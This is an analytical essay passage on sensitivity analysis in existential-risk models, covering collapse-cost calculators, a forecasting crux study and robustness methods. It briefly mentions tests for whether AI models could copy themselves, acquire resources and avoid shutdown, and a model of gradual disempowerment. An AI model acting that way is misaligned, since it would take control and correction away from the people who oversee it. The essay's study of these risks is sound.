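Other directions also hold in all six sets, but the agreement deserves less credit than it seems to when the model's structure guarantees it. For example, a preindustrial collapse is at least as harmful as an industrial one in every set, because the chain sends every preindustrial civilisation through the industrial state as it recovers. All six sets also make a preindustrial collapse harmful, and this agreement is more informative because the chain would have allowed the opposite.

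### Swapping inputs to find the disagreement

Arepo's 0.56 and Grilo's 0.02 lead to quite different priorities. To find which inputs cause the difference, one can start with Arepo's inputs, replace one group with Grilo's, and solve the chain again, restoring Arepo's values before trying the next group.

Grilo entered a 1% chance of extinction from every state. He gives a civilisation in a future time of perils a 66% chance of advancing to other worlds, a 33% chance of going straight to lasting security and no chance of collapse. Arepo gives the same civilisation a 64% chance of collapse, a 22% chance of extinction and a 14% chance of moving forward.

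| Inputs taken from Grilo | Relative cost after this swap alone | Change | Average change over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | – | – |
| Present perils | 0.72 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Preindustrial and industrial | 0.45 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Future perils | 0.09 | −0.47 | −0.52 |
| Multiplanetary | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| All four | 0.02 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

Arepo and Grilo disagree mostly about what happens to a civilisation after it has recovered. If Arepo believed that survivors were nearly certain to rebuild, his figure would only fall to 0.45. Adopting Grilo's more optimistic view of our present civilisation's prospects would move his figure further from Grilo's, because a collapse would then lose more.

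The same disagreement appears in their written exchange. Grilo argued in the comments under Arepo's post that humanity would very probably recover fully, by which he meant reaching our present state with roughly our present chances of becoming a benevolent interstellar civilisation. Even if everyone died, he thought another intelligent species would almost certainly evolve in time, and he put the chance of no full recovery at about 0.05% after an extinction like the one 66 million years ago. His argument assumes that a civilisation that regained our technology would have similar chances of going further, which Arepo doubts. Arepo replied that regaining modern technology might be fairly easy, but that getting beyond it became less and less plausible. With the fossil fuels burned, the phosphorus washed into the sea and much of the copper corroded, he could imagine people living with dangerous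 biotechnology for thousands of years before they could get back to the Moon.

The separate changes in the table add up to −0.42, but the gap they are supposed to explain is −0.54. The totals differ because the inputs multiply one another, so the effect of one swap depends on which others are already in place. With Arepo's odds for future perils, Grilo's recovery figures raise the survivors' chance of success from 0.23 to 0.30. With Grilo's odds for future perils, they raise it from 0.80 to 0.94, a larger increase because survivors who recover are then more likely to succeed.

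One could instead make the swaps one after another without undoing any. The shares then always add up to the whole gap, but the size of each share depends on the order. Grilo's figures for future perils lower the relative cost by 0.47 if they go in first, and by 0.61 if they go in after his figures for the present and for recovery. A modeller could therefore make the dispute look more or less one-sided by choosing the order.

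Shapley values remove that choice. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else has joined. Here the players are the four groups of inputs, and each group's share is its average effect over the 24 orders in which they can go in. The last column of the table gives these shares, which necessarily add up to the full −0.54. Future perils account for −0.52 of it, while the shares for the present and for recovery nearly cancel out.

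However, averaging includes mixtures of estimates that neither person would accept. Combining Grilo's figures for recovery and future perils with Arepo's for the present gives a relative cost of −0.06, which means that losing industrial civilisation would slightly improve humanity's chances. Grilo presumably has the same reasons for estimating a low extinction risk before and after a collapse, so it would be hard to accept half of his estimates and reject the other half. The shares also depend on how the modeller groups the inputs. With only four groups, it is easy to print the individual swaps beside the averages, and readers learn more from seeing both.

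### Small events in the full calculator

Arepo also used the full calculator, which divides each time of perils into years of technological progress, to estimate the long-run effects of events much smaller than those discussed so far. For each base scenario, he adjusted an input slightly to represent the event and compared the results. He called these estimates very naive.

David Denkenberger supplied a third set of inputs. He co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global catastrophes. His estimates fall between Arepo's two scenarios. They give a 0.62 chance of success from the present and a relative cost of 0.27 for a first preindustrial collapse, compared with Arepo's 0.44 in the pessimistic run and 0.17 in the optimistic one. The table gives costs as a fraction of the cost of extinction, and negative figures are again gains.

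| Event | Arepo, pessimistic | Arepo, optimistic | Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war without nuclear weapons, as lost technological progress | 0.019 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| The same war, as faster progress in harmful technologies | 0.012 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| Having averted the Covid pandemic | −0.0033 | −0.00016 (published as −0.0016) | +0.00021 |
| Saving one life | −4.7 × 10^−12 | −2.0 × 10^−13 | −1.4 × 10^−12 |

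The optimistic Covid figure seems to be a mistake. Arepo gives the gain as 0.00011V and the chance of success from the present as 0.70. Dividing the gain by the chance of success gives about 0.00016, but his published ratio is ten times that.

The two war rows cover different ways such a war could matter in the long run. It could set progress back by some years, or it could speed up the development of the technologies most likely to kill us. In both of Arepo's scenarios, the lost progress is about 1.6 times as harmful as the faster development of dangerous technologies. With Denkenberger's inputs, the faster development is about six times as harmful as the lost progress. A funder deciding whether to worry more about economic damage or arms races would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whose estimates they used.

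Denkenberger's inputs also reverse the sign for Covid, so that averting the pandemic would have slightly reduced humanity's chance of reaching the stars. This could be a real consequence of his inputs or a missing minus sign. His inputs still make lost technological progress harmful in the war case, so if Arepo represented Covid as a smaller loss of the same kind, averting it should have come out as a gain. Either way, the effect is a change of only 0.00013 in a probability of 0.62. That may be too small for the calculator to estimate reliably, since its inputs are guesses and its user picks one of three rules for how setbacks vary in size.

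Denkenberger's answers fall between Arepo's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for the large collapses but not for the small events. Denkenberger's estimates imply a loss of 0.0075V from faster harmful technologies, which is greater than in either of Arepo's runs. Two scenarios that give the highest and lowest results for one output may not do so for another. Arepo noticed that results for small events can be quite sensitive to which assumptions make a scenario pessimistic. Covid is the only event in the table whose effect changes sign, but the other effects still vary widely in size. The benefit of saving a life differs by a factor of more than twenty across the three columns.

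### Looking for cruxes without a shared model

Arepo and Grilo had filled in the same form, so the chain could account for the whole gap between their estimates. People who disagree about existential risk usually haven't filled in a shared form, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has still tried to find out why they disagree.

This comparison began with a 2022 tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists and "superforecasters", who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, argued for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Neither group changed the other's views much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

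One possible explanation was that they hadn't argued for long enough, or with the right people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. In this adversarial collaboration, opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven people who were worried about AI, most of them recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

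The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction and collapses that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. A collapse from which people recovered after ten thousand years wouldn't count, however badly they did afterwards, so the exercise left out the issue on which Arepo and Grilo disagree.

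At the start, the median sceptic gave a probability of 0.10% and the median concerned participant 25%. Two months later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned group had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the political response to AI since the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

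The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 candidate "cruxes", mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change people's forecasts for 2100. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then measured how much the answer would change one person's forecast on average (its value of information) and how much it would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts (its value of discrimination).

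The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
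|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging the two people's odds gives a 22% chance of a positive finding. Weighting the gap after each result by its chance gives an expected gap of roughly 21.7 points from these rounded figures, while Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48. Either way, the best available crux would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. A positive finding would drive the pair further apart, so they are likely to end up closer only because the tests will probably find nothing and Yael will then become less worried.

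Answering some questions would widen the gap on average. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant, would drop from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so Riley's estimate would most likely rise, moving further from Claire's. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their views. Answers on several popular topics, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% to 2030 or whether the government would require tests before AI systems were released, would not have moved the median member of either group.

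The effects are so small partly because a consistent forecaster's expected future forecast has to equal her present one. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever moving above 1%, since that alone would bring the average to 0.1%. The two groups also nearly agreed about AI's future capabilities, which might have seemed central to their dispute. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. Asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing, they gave median probabilities of 30% and 40%. Arepo and Grilo similarly are fairly close on whether survivors would rebuild but far apart on what comes next.

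The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't establish how common these patterns are. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that their conditional questions are ambiguous. A participant who becomes more worried on learning that a government has regulated AI may think the rules are harmful, or that something alarming must have happened to get them passed. The researchers believe most participants answered in the second way, taking the event as evidence about the world.

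The same ambiguity affects the relative cost of collapse. Grilo's inputs assign zero probability to falling from the present to a preindustrial state. If that happened, he would learn that civilisation was more fragile than he had thought, and he might well lower his estimates for the civilisation that followed. The calculator keeps his other inputs fixed, so his 0.02 does not reflect any such revision.

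A later check of the original tournament gives little help in choosing between the camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Even a clear win for one side would have been only a modest reason to trust its forecasts for 2100, because forecasting the next three years takes different skills from forecasting the next eighty.

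## Why some rankings survive imprecise inputs

The six sets of estimates put the relative harm of collapse anywhere from 0.02 to 0.96, yet a preindustrial collapse was harmful under all six. A ranking can survive that much disagreement because the disputed number affects both options equally, because one option is far ahead, or because the disputed number can only shift the result in one direction. It can also survive because the model cannot produce any other ranking, in which case the agreement is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

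### Unknowns that cancel

Suppose option A raises humanity's chance of long-run success by ΔA, option B raises it by ΔB, and success is worth V. The difference between them is:

V × ΔA − V × ΔB = V × (ΔA − ΔB)

If V is positive, which option is better depends only on the bracket. People disagree about V more than about anything else in these models. Arepo quotes upper estimates of the number of future lives that range from 10^45, for a Milky Way full of digital minds, to 10^58, for a supercluster of galaxies. Two people whose estimates of V differ by a factor of ten trillion can still rank A and B the same way.

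V, the value of success, must be positive, since a negative V would reverse every ranking, and it must be the same for both options. It doesn't cancel when one option has no bearing on the far future. If one programme will certainly save 1,000 people today and another adds one in a billion to the chance of success, the second is better only if V is worth more than 10^12 lives, so the funder has to estimate V.

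It also doesn't cancel fully if a collapse changes what success is worth. Let a success reached after a collapse be worth kV. Splitting the present's 0.52 on Arepo's simple inputs into paths without a collapse (0.38) and paths with at least one (0.14) gives:

relative cost of collapse = 1 − 0.23k / (0.38 + 0.14k)

V cancels out, but the ranking still depends on k, the value of a rebuilt civilisation's future relative to ours. Suppose programme A cuts the chance of extinction by 6 in 10,000 and programme B cuts the chance of a preindustrial collapse by 10 in 10,000. A is better if a collapse is less than 0.6 times as bad as extinction. This ratio is 0.56 when k is 1, which favours A, and 0.63 when k is 0.8, which favours B. The programmes tie when k is about 0.88, and it's hard to see how anyone could know whether a rebuilt civilisation's future would be 10% or 15% worse than ours.

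Delay alone probably wouldn't move k that far. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* cites a calculation by Bostrom that arriving ten million years late would make little relative difference to the value of settling the universe, though Arepo wonders whether a longer delay, still within the Earth's lifespan, might make a larger one. Differences in what people do with the future are a bigger worry. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if the likely futures were all either extremely good or comparatively worthless. One possible reason to expect this is that any surviving society will very likely converge on something close to its best possible form, which would put k near 1. The paper rejects the exclusive focus, arguing that people can influence the long-term future in many other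 ways.

### Gaps wider than the disagreement

A ranking can also survive because the options are so far apart that nobody's estimates reverse it. To check this, an analyst can find the switching value, the input value at which the ranking changes, and see whether anyone's estimate lies beyond it.

Arepo's comparison of a nuclear war with an AI takeover that kills everyone shows how narrow the gap can be. Let x be how many times as preventable the war is, for the same money, and C its relative cost. Then:

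value of preventing war / value of preventing takeover = x × C

With Arepo's figures of x = 2 and C = 0.51, the war programme wins by only 2%. It would lose if C were 0.49, or if the war were 1.9 times as preventable rather than twice. Arepo chose the figures to illustrate the reasoning, and they could not support a real recommendation.

The result is much more robust for other values of x. If the war would return civilisation to the preindustrial state, the relative costs from the six sets of estimates apply.

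| How many times as preventable the war is (x) | Switching value of C (1/x) | How many of the six should prefer the war programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6 |

At x = 2, the switching value falls in the middle of the disputed estimates. A hundredfold advantage would be decisive even on Grilo's estimate that a collapse is only 0.02 times as bad as extinction. But x is also a guess, and a funder who thinks x lies between 2 and 20, and C between 0.2 and 0.6, gets ratios from 0.4 to 12 and can't tell which programme is better.

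Arepo made a rough comparison of this kind in the comments under his 2025 essay, after Michael Dickens said he was more confident than Arepo that extinction risk matters most. Arepo assumed that a catastrophe short of extinction has a 1% to 2% chance of happening each year and would cut the chance of long-run success by a tenth or more. He put the chance of such a catastrophe over ten to twenty years at 20% to 35%, though 1% a year for ten years gives only about 10%. He concluded that these catastrophes are a substantially bigger threat than AI if the more conservative estimates of AI risk are right, but a substantially smaller one if the most pessimistic estimates are right.

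Extending his figures to 2100 makes the switching value easy to compare with real opinions. At 1% to 2% a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by then is 53% to 78%. If it would cost a tenth as much as extinction, the expected loss equals that from a 5% to 8% chance of an AI catastrophe. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, so neither is near the line. Each could rank the two threats confidently, and they would rank them in opposite orders. If the relative cost is Arepo's 0.56, however, the line moves to between 29% and 43%, and both should regard the other catastrophes as the larger threat. (Which threat is larger is a separate matter from which is easier to reduce.)

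### Inputs that push one way

People who disagree about the size of an input may still agree on whether increasing it would raise or lower the result. Arepo's 2025 essay, *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, contains a model simple enough to show when that agreement can support a ranking.

The essay begins with a parable about a civilisation that gets all its food from an immensely tall apple tree. It picks the lowest apples first and builds longer ladders as it goes. If it collapses and has to start again with short ladders, the low branches will be bare. The low apples stand for resources such as fossil fuels and rich ores. Scrap metal would help our successors for a while, but Arepo estimates that a society relying on scrap, recycling it once a decade and losing 5% each time, would use up half its stock in about 130 years.

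Let r be the yearly chance that a civilisation in a time of perils brings about its own collapse, and N the number of years it needs to get from dangerous weapons to the stars. Its chance of getting through without a collapse is:

(1 − r)^N

Like the stretch in the full calculator, the friction F multiplies the time that each new civilisation needs. After j collapses the chance is:

(1 − r)^(N × F^j)

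In the parable, when F is 2, the first civilisation picks the first 100 metres of the tree, the second reaches 300 metres and the third reaches 700.

Arepo's inputs are rough. For N he uses 120 years (from doubling Elon Musk's estimate for a Mars colony), 155 years (from a Metaculus forecast) and 360 years (from the more cautious of five people he asked). For r he uses 0.1% and 0.3%, which he added up from published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He also uses 1.6%, which he based on three Cold War near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. During the same crisis, one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to agree to a nuclear launch. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American attack. Arepo estimated the probability of escaping war each time and multiplied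 the three to get a 35% chance of having had no nuclear war in 80 years, which implies a risk of 1.3% a year. He raised this to 1.6% to allow for other near misses and other weapons.

We have survived the 80 years since 1945, so our exponent is N − 80. The next civilisation would have to start from the beginning.

| Yearly risk | Ours, N = 120 | Ours, N = 360 | Next, N = 120, F = 1.4 | Next, N = 120, F = 4 | Next, N = 120, F = 16 |
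|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 76% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 43% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 1.1% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These figures match Arepo's published tables except for the 89%, which he gives as 87% (0.997^40 = 0.887). His captions also overstate how fast friction compounds. With F at 1.4, the fourth civilisation would take 2.8 times as long as ours, not the four times he states.

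If we count only the next civilisation and assume that survivors will certainly rebuild, the relative cost of collapse is:

C = 1 − (1 − r)^(FN) / (1 − r)^(N − 80) = 1 − (1 − r)^((F − 1)N + 80)

When F is at least 1, the exponent is at least 80. Raising r makes 1 − r smaller, which makes the whole power smaller and C larger. Raising F also makes C larger. The table gives C for N = 120.

| Yearly risk | F = 1 | F = 1.4 | F = 4 | F = 16 |
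|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 0.3% | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |
| 1.6% | 0.72 | 0.88 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Arepo highlights the top right-hand case, where he gets 0.84 from rounded figures. He doesn't think anyone can estimate friction even to within a factor of ten, and across his range a collapse goes from nearly harmless to nearly as bad as extinction. But C never falls as one moves down or to the right, so its lowest value is in the top left-hand corner, where r is 0.1% and F is 1. A funder who accepts that r and F are at least that high needs to check only that case. C is 0.08 there, so preventing a collapse is better than preventing extinction if it is at least 13 times as easy, however high friction turns out to be.

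F might be less than 1. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that our successors might progress as easily as we did, or more easily, because we will have left so much refined material behind. Arepo replies that this is a single windfall, whereas depletion compounds with each collapse, that its effect is probably smaller than the other uncertainties, and that most of the material would corrode within a few centuries. The first reply matters little if we count only the next civilisation, since that is the one that would get the windfall. The second doesn't settle the direction, since even a small effect can change the sign. A better reply is that C rises with r as long as F is above 1 − 80/N, which is 0.33 when N is 120 and 0.78 when N is 360. The threshold is below 1 because survivors would have to repeat the 80 years we have already been through, even with no friction.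 When N is 120, salvage would have to make progress three times as fast as ours to reverse the direction.

A more serious weakness is that the formula gives our civilisation and the next one the same yearly risk. If only our own risk rises, C falls instead of rising. Suppose our successors face a risk of 0.3% a year with no friction, which gives them a 70% chance. If our own risk is 0.1%, we have a 96% chance and C is 0.27. If ours is 1.6%, we have a 52% chance and C is −0.33, meaning that a collapse would improve humanity's prospects. In the seven-state chain, using Grilo's more optimistic view of the present with Arepo's other estimates also made collapse relatively worse. So greater danger makes a collapse worse if the danger would return with the technology, as with nuclear weapons, but not if it is peculiar to our time.

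Risk might also depend on friction. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, suggested that a society with few non-renewable resources might have to become more sustainable to grow at all, and might end up wiser and safer. He also suggested that risk could rise, because survivors could inherit working nuclear weapons and spend a longer, poorer period surrounded by them. For small risks, the result depends roughly on r × F × N, so if fourfold friction also cut the yearly risk to a quarter, the two would cancel. Arepo thinks modellers can treat the inputs as independent at first and adjust them case by case. That is reasonable for a first look, but it no longer guarantees the direction of the result.

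Dickens objected that in the parable, bare lower branches make it harder to rebuild the long ladders, but people are fine once they have them. The parable therefore supports a claim about recovery, whereas Arepo wanted to show that success would be harder after recovery. Arepo conceded the point. This distinction has a large effect on the results in the table. If depletion only slows the climb back to dangerous technology, F is 1 during the time of perils, and C drops to 0.08 at a yearly risk of 0.1%.

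Stopping at the next civilisation also exaggerates the cost, because that civilisation might fall and leave survivors who try again. If F is 1 and every collapse has a 90% chance of recovery, adding up all the later attempts gives:

C = 1 / (1 + 9 × (1 − r)^80)

C still rises with r, but only from 0.11 at 0.1% to 0.29 at 1.6%, where the earlier table had 0.72.

The direction of Arepo's further conclusion is less secure. He argues that faster technological progress is desirable, other things equal, because it reduces N, and that it might be desirable even if it raised the risk of catastrophe. Suppose we need another 40 years at a risk of 0.3% a year, which gives us an 89% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If we needed only 20 years at the same yearly risk, the chance would be 94%. If the yearly risk rose to 0.6%, the chance would fall back to 89%, and at 0.9% it would be 83%. In general, speeding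 up progress helps only if the yearly risk rises by a smaller factor than the speed of progress does. People who argue about whether to speed up technology mostly disagree about whether this condition holds, and the model can't settle that.

He adds that a quicker outcome would use fewer resources and leave less friction for any successors, which could make speed worthwhile even if our own chances fell slightly. For example, if our chance fell from 89% to 88% while friction dropped from 4 to 2, the combined chance for the two civilisations would rise from 91% to 94%. But halving the friction would require saving a great deal of coal and copper.

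The essay's main conclusion is that longtermists should work on catastrophes short of extinction almost as urgently as on extinction, or more urgently if those catastrophes are more likely. Dickens replied that this depends on the numbers. He is right, because knowing that C rises with risk and friction isn't enough to determine whether it is 0.08 or 0.85. Arepo accepts that risk and friction might both be too low for this to matter, but says he hasn't seen anyone justify that assumption.

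He grants that the essay is irrelevant if AI will soon decide humanity's future, for good or ill, but replies that this may not happen. If AI arrives much later, other catastrophes have time to happen first. If a failed AI would only trigger a nuclear launch or shut down communications, preparing for collapse would help with AI as well. And if good AI merely speeds up ordinary life, the old dangers will remain. The chance that AI decides the future first reduces the value of preventing nuclear war and of preventing pandemics by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which of the two is better, though it does affect how either compares with work on AI.

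### Rankings that the model guarantees

In the seven-state chain, the chance of success is f from future perils, bf from the industrial state and abf from the preindustrial state, where a is the chance of recovering from the preindustrial state to the industrial one and b is the chance of recovering from there to future perils. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the preindustrial state can never have better prospects than the industrial one, nor the industrial one than future perils. All six people's estimates produce this order, but any probabilities would, so their agreement is not evidence for it. The top row of the table of nuclear war programmes, where nobody should prefer preventing the war if it is only as preventable as extinction, also holds for any inputs, because the chain can't make a collapse worse than extinction.

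The order may still be true, but supporting it requires an argument from outside the chain, and the benefits of a slow recovery for forests and the atmosphere count against it. The chain can't represent these benefits because it sends every civilisation to the same future time of perils. If civilisations that had been preindustrial had a separate time of perils, with a better chance of success, the order could reverse. On Arepo's inputs, that chance would have to be above 0.32, compared with 0.28 for the others. Adding the missing step from industrial back to preindustrial would not change the order, because a preindustrial civilisation would still have to industrialise first. Its chance of success would therefore still be *a* times that of an industrial civilisation.

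A modeller can usually tell whether a result is guaranteed in this way by looking for inputs, however implausible, that would reverse it. One of the six sets reverses the claim that settling other worlds helps, so the agreement among the other five at least reflects something about the opinions behind them.

The same check is useful for a claim about gradual disempowerment, a process in which people lose control of their institutions bit by bit as those institutions hand decisions to AI systems. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models H, the capacity of human institutions to contest and change what the AI systems recommend:

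H next year = H this year × (1 − δD − αu)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate without human deliberation. The rate δ measures how fast delegation erodes the capacity H, and α measures how fast disuse erodes it. The switch u is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo argues that once H falls below a threshold, rebuilding it would cost more than institutions are willing to spend, so the loss becomes irreversible. To test this, Sahoo varies the two rates.

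| Scenario | δ | α | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 |
| Aggressive | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 |

The date varies widely, but capacity crosses the threshold every time, and Sahoo concludes that the threshold is "not an artifact of specific parameters".

Because both rates are positive, the bracket is never greater than 1 and capacity can never rise. If institutions keep delegating even a small fixed share of decisions, capacity shrinks towards zero and must eventually fall below any threshold above zero. The rates determine only when this happens. For example, with full delegation, constant disuse and a threshold at a tenth of the original capacity, the three scenarios cross it after about 45, 12 and 6.5 years. The only exception is if delegation dies away while people keep using their capacity. Sahoo says that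 institutions with high initial capacity can limit delegation, but the three scenarios vary the rates of loss, not the starting capacity or how delegation responds to it.

The equation also works the same way above and below the threshold. All losses are permanent because it has no term for recovery. If training and recruitment instead restored 2% of the missing capacity each year, capacity under full delegation and constant disuse would settle at 29% of its original level in the conservative scenario, 10.5% in the baseline and 6% in the aggressive one. Only the last is below a threshold of 10%. Whether humanity crosses the threshold therefore depends on the recovery rate, which the sensitivity analysis left at zero. Sahoo also reports that a thorough redesign of institutions would let capacity recover, although the equation as written doesn't allow it.

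Evidence that lost capacity doesn't come back would be a better defence than the three scenarios, and Sahoo offers some. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and didn't return to its old level when the economy recovered. As Sahoo acknowledges, this is one country over one period. A budget is also only a rough measure of what people in an institution can do. The paper also describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of total federal spending, which can't be right because the federal government spends trillions.

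### Agreement between different models

Varying a model's inputs can't reveal that its form guarantees a result, so a natural remedy is to build several models. Levins (1966) defended this approach in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, and philosophers of science have argued since then about how much it achieves.

Levins, a population biologist, thought a faithful model of an ecosystem would be useless because it might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. He preferred to give up precision. His models often assume only that one quantity rises or falls as another rises, and they predict inequalities, such as a difference between tropical and temperate species. But even a loose model contains artificial assumptions, and a result might come from those. He therefore proposed treating the same problem with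 several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. He called a result they all agree on a "robust theorem".

Levins's example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One model has two distinct habitats, and another has a continuous range. Both assume that evolution moves towards the best available outcome, and both ignore genetics, so their agreement might come from these shared assumptions. He therefore added a third model with an explicit gene in two variants, and it supported the same conclusion.

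He also gave an example of a result that isn't robust. Two well-known models imply that species which breed faster will have smaller populations on average. They agree because they share a flaw. In both, a high breeding rate also makes the population crash faster when it outgrows its resources, which nobody intended. Adding predators can reverse the result. If g is the breeding rate, K the largest population the environment can support and p the rate at which predators take animals, the simpler model's population settles at K × (1 − p/g), which rises with g.

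Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected the method. According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, they concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". Levins's phrase doesn't specify how different the models must be before their lies count as independent, and if every model is false, it isn't obvious why a conclusion they share should be true. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, replied on his behalf that in evolutionary genetics robustness analysis is a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* defends him by denying that he meant the method to guarantee true results. On that reading, he wanted to keep modelling lively, and anyone could still challenge a result by exposing a contradiction in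 it.

Orzack and Sober's doubts apply more strongly to models of civilisation than to models of animals. When biologists' models agree, they can check the result by counting fruit flies, as Levins did, but nobody can count rebuilt civilisations. A preindustrial collapse is harmful in Arepo's simple calculator, his full calculator and his friction model, but he built all three, and his inputs to each make the next time of perils harder to get through than the last. In the friction model, setting F to 1 or more guarantees that a collapse does harm. The three results are therefore closer to one opinion worked out in three ways than to three independent findings.

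A model that started from the opposite opinion would be a better test. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* mentions the possibility that people who had lived through a collapse might be much more cautious about dangerous technology, giving the first rebuilt civilisations better chances than ours. If someone built that caution into a model and a collapse still came out as harmful across a wide range of inputs, the agreement with Arepo's models would be much stronger evidence.

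## Varying one input, many inputs and whole scenarios

Arepo's friction model has three inputs, so algebra shows whether increasing each one raises or lowers the result. The seven-state chain has 16 free probabilities, and the full calculator has about 65 parameters. With that many inputs, a modeller usually has to run the model repeatedly with different values to see whether the ranking changes. The available tests differ in how many runs they need and which ranking reversals they can find.

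### One input at a time

The test that needs the least computation varies one input at a time. The analyst chooses a baseline, a low and a high value for each input. She runs the model with one input at its low value and then at its high value, and returns that input to its baseline before moving the next. She then ranks the inputs by how far each one moves the result. For 65 inputs this takes 131 runs, including the baseline. At Arepo's 153 seconds a run, the full calculator would need about five and a half hours.

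The test misses anything that happens only when two inputs move together, which can include a reversal. Suppose a dollar spent on preventing a preindustrial collapse averts 3.85 times as much probability as a dollar spent on preventing extinction. Collapse work is then the better buy as long as the relative cost of collapse is above 1 / 3.85, or 0.26. On Arepo's inputs to the simple chain the relative cost is 0.56, so the lead looks comfortable. Now consider two changes to those inputs:

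- Later civilisations are safer. In a future time of perils, 0.1 of probability moves from extinction to becoming multiplanetary.
- We are in more danger. In the present time of perils, 0.1 of probability moves from becoming multiplanetary to extinction.

In the table, work to prevent extinction is worth humanity's whole chance of success per unit of extinction risk removed. Work to prevent collapse is worth 3.85 times the loss from a collapse.

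| Inputs | Relative cost of collapse | Worth of extinction work | Worth of collapse work | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo's | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.12 | Collapse work |
| Later civilisations safer | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.85 | Collapse work |
| Present more dangerous | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.82 | Collapse work |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.53 | Extinction work |

Neither change reverses the ranking alone, but the two together do. An analyst who added up the separate effects would miss the reversal, because the sum predicts a relative cost of 0.27, just above the 0.26 threshold. The relative cost depends on survivors' prospects divided by ours. One change raises the numerator and the other lowers the denominator, so each makes the other's effect larger.

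*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much varying one input at a time leaves out. All the combinations of three inputs can be drawn as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and every point it reaches lies within a sphere that fills about half the cube. The equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space with ten inputs, and about four millionths with 16. Volume is a crude measure of what is missed, since the combinations in most corners may be ones nobody finds plausible, but the reversal in the table is in a corner.

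Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third tested sensitivity by changing one input at a time. That is adequate for a linear model, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, but fewer than one in ten of the papers used a model that was clearly linear. The reviewers can see why analysts still use the method, since it shows which input caused a change in the output and makes the model less likely to crash.

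### Screening

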